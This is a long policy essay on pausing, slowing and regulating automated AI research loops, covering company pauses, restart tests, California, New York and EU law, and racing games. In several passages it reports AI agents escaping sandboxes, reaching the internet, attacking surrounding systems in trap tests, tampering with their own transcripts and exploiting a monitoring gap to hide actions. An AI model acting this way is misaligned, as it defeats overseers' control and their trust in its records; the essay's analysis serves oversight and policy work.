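Anthropic's pauses were narrower than OpenAI's. In an August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had also broken into real organisations during tests. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. That claim now looks overconfident, although Anthropic did not stop work on a whole class of models as OpenAI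 did.

### Did a written rule cause any of them?

The restrictions on OpenAI's Astra model are the closest example. OpenAI's framework already required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level. In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level for cybersecurity, and it tightened controls before it knew for certain. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) calls this possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over cyber risk. OpenAI had also tightened controls in June, as its models approached its highest threshold for biology, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*.

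The framework therefore included a trigger and a requirement for safeguards, but it did not specify a two-week pause or the test for ending one. OpenAI wrote the new security requirements during the pause, then decided for itself that it had met them.

Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes a February dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Outside experts said the framework required safeguards against misalignment, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this one had not shown it could. That would be harder to argue about the agents in the July attack, which reportedly worked on their own for days.

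OpenAI published a rule in August that staff should pause an activity after a serious alarm that they can't dismiss. In September, staff stopped the affected run, in line with that rule. The company then paused its other frontier work for 11 days. This wider pause seems to have been a cautious decision made at the time, since the rule covered only the activity behind an alarm.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also looks like a matter of judgement. Altman had told the journalist Alex Heath in August that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", as thezvi quotes him. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says the company uses signs of misalignment during training to help decide whether to continue or change a run. That gives staff useful flexibility, but an outsider could not tell how many such signs should stop a run.

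OpenAI's leaders were willing to slow down in 2026, when Altman said it was "a good time to slow down", so the gaps in the rules mattered less than they might have. A written rule matters most when the company would rather continue, and none of these pauses is a clear case of a rule making a reluctant company stop.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

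According to The Next Web's summary, Anthropic argues that the world becomes less safe if one company stops while its rivals race ahead. This depends on how risky each company is and how the rivals respond. Suppose two companies each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.75%. If one company pauses, the chance falls to 5%, so the pause increases the overall risk only if the other company's risk then nearly doubles, to more than 9.75%.

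Now suppose the company that pauses is the more careful one, with a risk of 2% against its rival's 8%. A pause lowers the combined risk from about 9.8% to 8%. It then does harm if the rival's risk rises by about a quarter, perhaps because the rival gains customers and staff and feels free to hurry. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger if Anthropic is more careful than its competitors, though every company can believe that about itself.

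How much stopping a loop helps also depends on the source of the danger. If Anthropic's own research loop is hiding errors from its staff, stopping that loop removes the danger whatever other companies do. But if the danger is that many companies will soon have models able to design weapons, one company's pause may delay it only slightly.

Critics see the change as part of a wider retreat. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine leading AI companies twice a year, has warned that many companies building frontier models are quietly backing away from safety commitments. The new condition protects people least when the race is close, which is when companies have the most reason to cut corners. A company has to stop only if it has a significant lead, so two companies that are level can both continue. Leads are also hard to judge from outside because companies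 keep their best models private for months.

OpenAI's experience weakens the case for dropping the pledge entirely. It stopped important parts of its training for two weeks and later for 11 days, without any agreement with its rivals, and still began releasing Astra on September 3. This suggests that a company could pledge to stop alone to repair a fault in its own loop, but might make a long halt over a shared danger conditional on others joining. OpenAI's pauses don't show that a company could withstand stopping alone for a year.

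### How much to slow

Stopping the loop is the right response to an escape. If the loop is behaving well but improving faster than people can follow, stopping it may be a mistake, and the company might instead slow it in one of several ways.

| Approach | What it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full halt | All research by the loop | It also stops safety research that needs the loop |
| Cap on computing power | Research beyond a fixed amount of computing | Better software loosens the cap |
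| Limit on capability growth | Use of models that improve too much within a period | The company learns a model's abilities only after training it |
| If-then reallocation | High-risk research, once it crosses a threshold | Safety research can also improve capabilities |

A complete halt is the easiest option to check, because any loop activity is a violation. It is also the most disruptive, and pressure to end it will grow every day. People can keep developing new methods during the halt, so a loop might restart with a backlog of improvements and make a sudden jump in capability.

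A cap on computing power is easy to measure and leaves researchers free to choose their experiments, but the company would have to keep lowering it to get the same effect. The computing power needed to train a model to a given level has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, better software would make up for a 50% cut in less than eight months. In the accelerating loop that Chan and colleagues describe, software quality soon takes only about six weeks to double, and better software would then make up for the same cut in that time.

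Limiting capability growth avoids this problem because the limit applies to the result. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or 3.5 a quarter. If a rule allowed seven points a quarter, twice that pace, a loop that raised the index ten times as fast as today would use up its allowance in about 18 days. The loop could still make models cheaper, but it could not use a model above the limit in its research until the next quarter.

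An average score can hide a large jump in one dangerous ability, such as hacking. A company might also test its models less thoroughly when it is close to the limit. So the limit would need separate measures for the most dangerous abilities, and outsiders would have to run the tests. The limit would work best as a rule about which models may do research, since nobody knows precisely how capable a model will be before it is trained.

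The Institute for Progress's conditional plan would move computing power and staff out of a high-risk activity only once that activity crosses its threshold. Some would go to serving customers and developing new applications, and the rest to making further automation safer, either by improving the models or by preparing society for what they can do.

This is easier to accept than a halt because the resources stay in use. The institute also hopes that people who disagree about whether an explosion is coming could agree on a threshold, since those who don't expect an explosion would expect the threshold never to apply. It leaves open which activities to slow, how best to divide the freed resources, and whether the government should influence that division. It also asks how much time policymakers would have for a decision if progress stays exponential.

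OpenAI tried something similar in August without a formal rule. Altman said it had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and the new monitoring systems. Yet researchers seem to have moved much of the restricted Astra work to other models. Any rule that restricts a single activity encourages the same shift, so an if-then rule has to specify where the resources may go or also restrict close substitutes.

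Even then, some of the permitted work would feed back into the loop. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better researcher, and money from customers can buy more chips for the next round of training. These effects don't make the plan fail, because it is meant to gain time for safeguards rather than to end progress. But the institute's definition of pacing covers only moving resources out of the risky work, so a working rule would also need a test for when to move them back.

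### What should allow a restart

OpenAI's September pause shows what such a test might include. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the company's account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped from sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on October 1.

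This is much better than waiting a fixed number of days, but OpenAI's main reassurance was only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. A route that took a capable agent some effort could still exist.

Outside checks were also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research reported on October 22 that one of the weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's monitoring could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw in widely* (2026), OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. By then, training had been running again for three weeks. A stricter rule would have required outsiders to confirm the main repairs before training resumed, and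 set them a deadline so that a slow review couldn't extend the pause indefinitely.

Some of the tests should come from the failure that caused the stop. After July, OpenAI turned the hardest tasks in the original evaluation into traps that tested whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of these tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Separately, OpenAI paused internal deployment of a model built for long tasks and wrote new tests based on its recorded failures. Improving the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely once it was back in use.

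Before a loop restarts, it should have to pass a test based on its last failure, but that test is not enough. OpenAI rebuilt its defences in response to the July incident, and the September escape then exploited a different weakness. A restart should therefore also require a search for other kinds of failure, ideally by people who did not design the repair.

The company also has to decide where to restart from, because a problem can begin well before anyone catches it. In July, the early signals came weeks before the breach. Suppose a monitor catches a research model corrupting data on a Friday, and investigators find signs that the corruption began three weeks earlier. Restarting from Thursday's backup would keep three weeks of damage. The loop should go back to a point before the first sign, and people should recheck everything the model produced after that point.

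Restarting in stages limits the harm if the repair has failed. OpenAI cleared its research jobs one at a time in August, and did smaller training runs before the largest. In the proofs example, the company could first let its agents run small experiments without internet access, then restore their old computing budget, and finally approve a new successor model. A second escape at any stage would halt the work again.

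The faster a loop runs, the harder these conditions will be to keep. If research were running at ten times today's pace, an 11-day pause would give up about as much progress as research now makes in 110 days, and a rival might gain that much in the meantime. To keep people under this pressure from setting the restart test, the company should set it before the loop starts, and a body outside the research team should judge whether the loop has passed.

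Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September that further scaling should depend on whether developers can demonstrate that their systems remain safe, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026). By that standard, failing to find the cause of a problem would be a reason to keep a stopped loop from restarting. The company could still return to an older model it understood and have people do the work the newer one had taken over, as long as it kept enough staff who knew how.

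## What do existing and proposed laws require?

Suppose a company wants to hand most of its research to a model it has not released, starting on February 1, 2027. It trained the model in California with more than 10^26 computing operations, its 2026 revenue was over $500 million, and some of its researchers work in New York and Dublin. Under the laws of California, New York and the European Union, it could start without anyone's permission, but it would have to write and follow a safety policy and report some risks to officials, possibly after the work had begun. It is unclear how far the European rules apply to a model that never leaves the company.

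### California holds a company to its own policy

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The act's heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

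The company in the example must publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten topics the framework must cover, two of which apply directly to a research loop. The company must describe how it reviews risks and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

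Before February 1, the company has to carry out whatever review its framework promises. The law does not specify what the review must find. A framework could require an outside team to spend a month trying to break the company's controls, or it could let the chief executive approve the loop after reading a short summary.

SB 53 also lets a company change its commitments, but it must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, when the law was already in force. Breaking a commitment while it is still in the framework is unlawful, so disputes like the one over whether OpenAI followed its own framework for GPT-5.3-Codex can go to the state's attorney general.

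The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. The state might therefore first read about the loop in April or later. The public would not read about it, because the summaries are confidential and the public report on a new model is due only when the company makes the model available to a third party.

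Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists amendments that removed the requirement to publicly disclose assessments of internal models, dropped contractors from whistleblower protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. At the median rate for OpenAI's researchers in October, $1 million would pay for one day of agent time for about 400 people. A fine of that size would hardly deter a frontier company, though the publicity from being fined might.

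The definition of catastrophic risk leaves out much of what makes a loop worrying. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A loop that doubled the speed of progress, or left nobody able to explain the newest model, would not meet this definition unless the company could foresee it leading to such an incident.

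The duty to report incidents is also narrow, and it is unclear whether it covers the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack was serious and involved internal models, but there were no reports of injuries. Three of the law's four kinds of "critical safety incident" require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, as Chan and colleagues point out. But the fourth category excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and the agents were taking part in a hacking test. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applied, and others could reply that the test was meant to elicit hacking, not deception. A law meant to alert officials to escaping models should make clear whether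 developers must report an incident like this.

### When internal use becomes "extensive"

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how American and European rules treat models used only inside companies. It finds that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many hours the model is used, how deeply it is connected to other systems, or how much the company relies on its work.

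The start of "extensive use" is clear enough when a company hands over most of its research on a fixed date, but most loops grow gradually. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents overtook its staff in working hours over a few months. A company in that position could defend May, July or September as the start of extensive use.

A related problem is that the company itself decides which changes to a model already in use are big enough to require a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses an internal model in January, then trains it further every day and connects it to new tools throughout February. The company may have judged each change to be minor, yet by March the model may be much more capable. The next quarterly summary should cover the result, but officials receive neither the underlying test data nor any independent way to check the summary.

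One proposed remedy is to attach duties to what a system does, such as performing work the company relies on or operating with reduced safeguards. This matches the danger well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the system. Another is to require developers to comply once the total computing power used to run a model passes a threshold. A threshold is harder to evade but tracks risk less closely. For research loops, it looks like the better first trigger, because companies can measure their agents' computing use and a regulator could ask about the quality of the work afterwards.

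### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, a month before the company's start date. Lawmakers rewrote it to follow California's law closely. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's phrases about internal use almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also lists the review before extensive internal use among the amended law's requirements.

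New York's law is somewhat stricter than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. The company can use a different reporting schedule only if the state's new AI office agrees. Companies must report critical incidents to the office within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

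Large developers also have to register in New York. According to Kwon and Casper, they must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and renew it every two years. California has no such register and relies on officials to work out which companies its law covers. Registration identifies the company but not its models, so an official could know about a developer without knowing that it has a research model far ahead of anything on sale.

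The New York law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. It probably covers the loop, because the company has researchers there. A rival with all its staff and computers in California could avoid the law as long as it gave no one else access to the model.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. These would address a weakness that Kwon and Casper found in both California and New York, where no independent party has to verify what a company reports about its internal models. But a year is a long interval for a research loop. Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, so a company could replace a model several times between audits. The auditor could still check whether the company followed its procedures for each model.

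### Does the EU AI Act reach a model used only internally?

The EU's AI Act does not clearly state whether it covers internal deployment. The legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, revised 2026) concludes that the Act can reasonably be read to cover most internal deployment, but that the question remains open.

The argument starts from a distinction between an AI model and an AI system, which is a model combined with the tools and software it needs to act. The Act applies to companies "putting into service" an AI system, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The company seems to meet this definition if it lets its Dublin researchers use a research agent.

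General-purpose models are a harder case, because the Act applies to them only once a company has placed them on the market. Pistillo relies on recital 97, an explanatory passage at the front of the Act. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own system and puts that system into service. A research agent needs access to code, computing power and other tools, so almost any model that runs a loop would be part of a system in this sense.

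The company could reply that its research falls under an exception in the same recital, which exempts purely internal processes from the duties for models if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But a loop that builds the company's next product is hard to call inessential. A court might also give the recital less weight, because recitals help to interpret a law's articles but cannot override them. Pistillo argues that leaving out internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on narrow models but not those built on the more capable general ones.

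The company might then try to claim the exemption for systems developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act does not define this phrase, so Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from product research. Under that law, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run at full production scale. By analogy, training a small, deliberately deceptive model to study deception would be scientific research, while finding ways to use chips more efficiently would be product research.

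The loop in the example fails both the scale and purpose tests for the exemption. But neither test is reliable in general, because the Large Hadron Collider is enormous yet plainly scientific, and a discovery made for its own sake can end up in the next commercial model. The exemption could matter more for a laboratory that trains a model only for research and sells nothing.

A separate exemption covers research and testing on a model before it enters service. On Pistillo's reading, this exemption ends when the company starts using the model internally, so the Act would start to apply on February 1 in the example, well before any public release. A company with no staff in the EU might still be covered if people there used the loop's output. If the company kept both the loop and its results in California, the Act would probably not apply until the company released something in Europe.

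### What the European code adds

If the Act applies, the most relevant details are in the code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show they meet their duties. The code lists "capabilities to automate AI research and development" among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories have to describe how they use a model "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models" and outline how they intend to develop it over the next six months, including with the help of other AI.

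One European provision comes close to setting a condition for starting the loop. As Pistillo quotes it, signatories may proceed with the development or use of a model only if they have determined its systemic risks to be "acceptable". But signatories set their own criteria for what is acceptable, so a company could set weak criteria and meet them. California and New York require a review but don't specify what must follow from it.

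The code also deals with gradual growth better than a quarterly report does. Two of the main ways a loop expands are through new tools and more computing power for running a model, and either can oblige the company to update its risk report. But the company has to update the report only when the change is material, which again depends largely on its own judgement.

Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would mainly see a high-level framework for a purely internal model, because the detailed report is due only when a model is placed on the market. But they also accept the argument, based on recital 97, that building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market. If that argument is right, the detailed report would seem to be due too. The European Commission could settle this with a paragraph of guidance, which would greatly affect what regulators learn about research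 loops.

### Bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers have proposed giving the government much deeper access to companies' internal models, but no way to stop companies from using those models internally. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The bill's main penalty is a ban on deployment, which it defines as giving access to somebody outside the developer's custody.

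The company in the example could therefore refuse to cooperate and still run the loop, as long as it released nothing. Kwon and Casper also identify a circular problem, which is that officials can demand information only from developers they know about, but a company with purely internal models may give no sign that it has anything to inspect. New York's register would let officials know which developers exist, but they might still not know which ones have internal models to inspect.

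Later bills address self-improving AI research more directly. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, refers to models that accelerate AI research. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security had already told the Commerce Department to test whether models could "automate development and deployment of other models". A duty to report incidents would involve officials after something had gone wrong, so it would not give them a decision to make before February 1. The FRONTIER Act followed in July 2026. Neither bill would bind the company unless Congress passed it.

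The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, first introduced in 2025, would protect people who report AI dangers from retaliation. California already protects some employees, but only those responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". An engineer who noticed that agents were corrupting training data might not qualify. California's law covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain colleagues, but not to outside evaluators. This omission matters because two of the employees OpenAI dismissed in October said they had lost their jobs over contact with evaluators. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Kwon and Casper.

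Congress could also remove existing duties by passing a law that overrides state laws. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's alert, describes the New York law as in tension with the Trump administration's push for one federal law instead of a "fragmented patchwork of state laws". In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, though an executive order cannot itself repeal them.

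Companies fairly complain that they must report the same incident to two states on different deadlines. California has partly addressed this by letting its emergency office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. Congress could take the same approach to rules on internal use. If it displaced the state laws without replacing their provisions on internal models, no American frontier AI law would require a company to review a self-improving research loop before starting it, and only the voluntary White House accord would remain.

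### What companies report and what researchers want to know

Chan and colleagues find that mandatory reporting either poorly covers the use of AI in internal research or does not specify which indicators companies should report. The table compares the main items on their list with current rules. The European column assumes that a company has signed the code and that the Act covers its internal model.

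| What Chan and colleagues want reported | California and New York | European code |
|---|---|---|
| How research spending is divided between people, experiments and running AI researchers | No set figure | No set figure |
| What share of research contributions AI systems produce | No set figure | A description of how the model helps to develop others |
| How fast AI is progressing | No set figure | A general plan for the next six months of development |
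| How the company decides to widen internal use | The framework describes a review before extensive use | The company must first judge the risks acceptable |
| Incidents involving internal models | Only those that count as critical | Serious incidents throughout the model's life |

The laws cover procedures better than quantities. An official in Sacramento could learn that a company has a committee for reviewing internal AI use, but not that its agents had gone from doing a tenth of the research to doing most of it since the last summary.

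The Institute for Progress would leave publication of most of these figures voluntary. It wants Congress to pass a transparency law covering risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and model behaviour specifications, which are documents setting out how a company's models should act. Inspectors could compare a research agent's conduct with a specification, but they could not use the specification to find out how much research the agent was doing.

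Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily published useful figures, but each company chose its own measures and can stop publishing when the results are bad. A modest change would be to add a short, standard set of figures to the confidential summaries that large developers already send to California and will soon send to New York. The states would need staff who could interpret the figures, and an emergency services office is unlikely to have them.

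Additional reporting would still not give anyone outside the company a say before the loop starts. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluation of AI systems before internal deployment. In the example, an evaluator would then have to examine the model before February 1, so the company could not set the start date entirely on its own.

### Who escapes

A start-up founded to automate AI research could avoid most of these duties while doing the work they are meant to cover. Suppose it has raised $2 billion from investors, has no customers, and trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. Because investment does not count as revenue, the start-up is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a framework or have to send summaries of internal risk,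 and it must publish a report only if it gives a third party access to the model.

Revenue is a poor measure for this purpose, because a company that keeps its best model for research may sell very little. The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A start-up that passed $500 million in March 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028, ten months later. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, an accelerating loop doubles its speed in less time.

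The Californian and New York laws do not apply to a developer whose models all take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Each year, increasingly capable models will fall below this limit. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling about threefold a year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. A successful research loop would shorten that time by finding more efficient ways to train.

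Companies can also run a loop on another developer's model. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use" for training. On the most natural reading, a company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with far less than 10^26 operations is not a frontier developer, even if it runs a million copies of the model to do research.

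The European rules have a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A company that only runs the model could still count as its user under the AI Act, but most duties for users concern high-risk applications such as hiring.

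The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs, according to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*. The amended definition leaves them out. The amendments also widened the law in one respect, by removing a cost condition. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original applied only to models whose training had cost over $100 million, a condition that would have excluded more models as computing got cheaper.

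Lawmakers set these limits to avoid burdening small companies behind the frontier, and a start-up with few chips can run only a small loop. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and that it might then need to legislate again. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. New York's office will report annually from 2028 and include any recommended changes.

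Chan and colleagues would place the strongest duties on companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI research ability, or above some threshold of it. This would cover the start-up with no revenue, and it could cover the company using a downloaded model if the rule applied to whoever runs the system. It would also cover a university group testing the same model on a few machines, so the rule would need a second condition, such as a minimum amount of computing power used to run research agents. The start-up's cloud provider could confirm that amount from its bills, but a company that owned its data centres would be reporting its own use.

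## How could competing companies and countries be held to the same limits?

California cannot inspect a data centre in Shenzhen, and most of its AI rules don't apply to a start-up with no revenue, even one in California. A company that slows its research loop may therefore fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

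People who want to slow automated research often describe competition between companies or countries as a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each side gains by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Some participants disputed that description at an October 2026 meeting organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who attended, decided to check it with a small game.

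### Whether to start when a rival might

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, imagines two parties, which could be companies or countries, each deciding whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gets a benefit of 1, which the other doesn't share, but causes expected damage of r to each party. Conitzer first assumes that the damage adds up, so if both start, each suffers 2r. The table shows one party's payoffs, and the other's are symmetric.

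| | Rival starts | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| This party starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| This party holds back | −r | 0 |

In both columns, starting instead of holding back changes the party's payoff by 1 − r. It therefore pays to start whenever r is below 1, whatever the rival does. But once r is above 1/2, two parties that both start end up worse off than if neither had. Conitzer tries three values:

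- At r = 1/4, both start and each gains 1/2, so neither has any reason to want a limit.
- At r = 3/4, both start and each loses 1/2, although both could have had 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- At r = 3/2, starting hurts the party that does it more than it helps, so neither starts.

Under this assumption, the parties need an agreement only in the middle range. Most people at the meeting thought r was far above 3/2. If they were right, a well-informed, selfish company would hold back without a treaty.

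Conitzer then assumes that a second loop adds no danger to the first. This would be true if recursive self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody yet knows which. At r = 3/2, a party that starts a loop loses 1/2 whatever its rival does. A party that holds back loses 3/2 if its rival starts and nothing if its rival also holds back. In this game, which game theorists call a Stag Hunt, each party does best by copying the other. There are two stable outcomes, a safe one where both hold back and a terrible one where both start.

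Conitzer compares the situation to two tenants who like candles and share a duplex that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may reason that the house will either burn down or not regardless, so they may as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks people would end up in this absurd position only by habit, because they had always lit small candles and carried on when the shops started selling only very large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

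The second game can be used to calculate how much trust a party needs. Holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival starts is below 1 − 1/r, which is one third at r = 3/2 and 90% at r = 10. Assurance about the rival therefore matters most to parties that are moderately worried. A very frightened party should hold back even with little assurance. A party that puts r below 1 will start however good the inspections are, unless evidence of danger or a penalty for starting changes its mind.

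Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between his two assumptions. If the second loop adds half as much damage as the first, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for r between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt for r between 1 and 2. So either description could be right, depending on how dangerous the technology is.

Nobody knows r, and the game treats it as the same for both sides. At the FAR.AI meeting, Conitzer's group tried to list the conditions under which starting would make sense. Their suggestions ranged from fixing security flaws to ensuring that AI would not send out probes to take over most of the universe. Conitzer concluded that the group members had different outcomes in mind, and that people don't yet understand the risks well enough to call recursive self-improvement safe. He also admits that real companies may never face a single decision point, though they could create one by agreeing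 on a clear red line.

### Why better monitoring can make things worse

*Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by researchers at MIT and Columbia, models the rivalry between two firms over time rather than as a single decision. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes the main results in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. In the model, each firm's work on its technology raises the chance of a disaster that would permanently wipe out both firms' profits. Each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational, meaning it would stop if it learned that the other had stopped, or whether it would keep racing regardless.

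If the firms can monitor each other precisely enough, every equilibrium ends with both stopping. Otherwise the result depends on trust. With low trust, they race until the disaster, which is certain to happen eventually. With intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing until the disaster are both stable, as in Conitzer's second game. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever shrinks with the square of the odds that a rival is rational, so making those odds ten times as good cuts the chance roughly a hundredfold.

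Better monitoring does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* finds that at intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can destroy an agreement to stop before it becomes fast enough to support one. Suppose two companies agree to stop on March 1. If each would need six months to find out whether the other had stopped, waiting for proof would mean six more months of danger, so a company with reasonable trust in its rival may as well stop on time. If finding out takes a month, each is tempted to keep running until it has checked. If it takes a day, a company that kept going would be caught almost immediately and its rival would start again, so cheating would gain it very little.

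This result comes from a simple model of two firms, and at least half a dozen companies are near the frontier. It still suggests that companies would do better to have fast checks ready and then stop on the same day than to announce a joint halt and build the monitoring later.

### Slowing down by law and by choice

The mildest recent proposal is a July 2026 letter in which employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated research, but not to slow it yet.

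In September, Dario Amodei went further, proposing that companies accept embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation based on five principles. The first three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement and a power to pace the frontier, would limit the research loop directly.

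The speed limit would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified agency could extend the wait. In Burtsev's example, a gain in research ability grows about fivefold in a year when each model generation takes three months, but only about 2.4-fold if a wait adds two and a half months to each generation.

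The AI Futures Project expects a more modest effect on the dates that matter most. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, in the group's modelling, a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges. They also assume that the rule covers every small improvement, whereas under Amodei's wording a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant.

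Anthropic has started a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its security and alignment work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to safety and alignment. Lifland's group estimates that the six-week delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues during it. The 14-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it in place throughout the acceleration.

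Rivals can't confirm either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see the day pretraining starts. The blogger still believes the company moved something, because its stock market prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. The 14-day rule is even harder to check, since safety research is exempt and Anthropic decides what qualifies. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the prospectus also states that Anthropic's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

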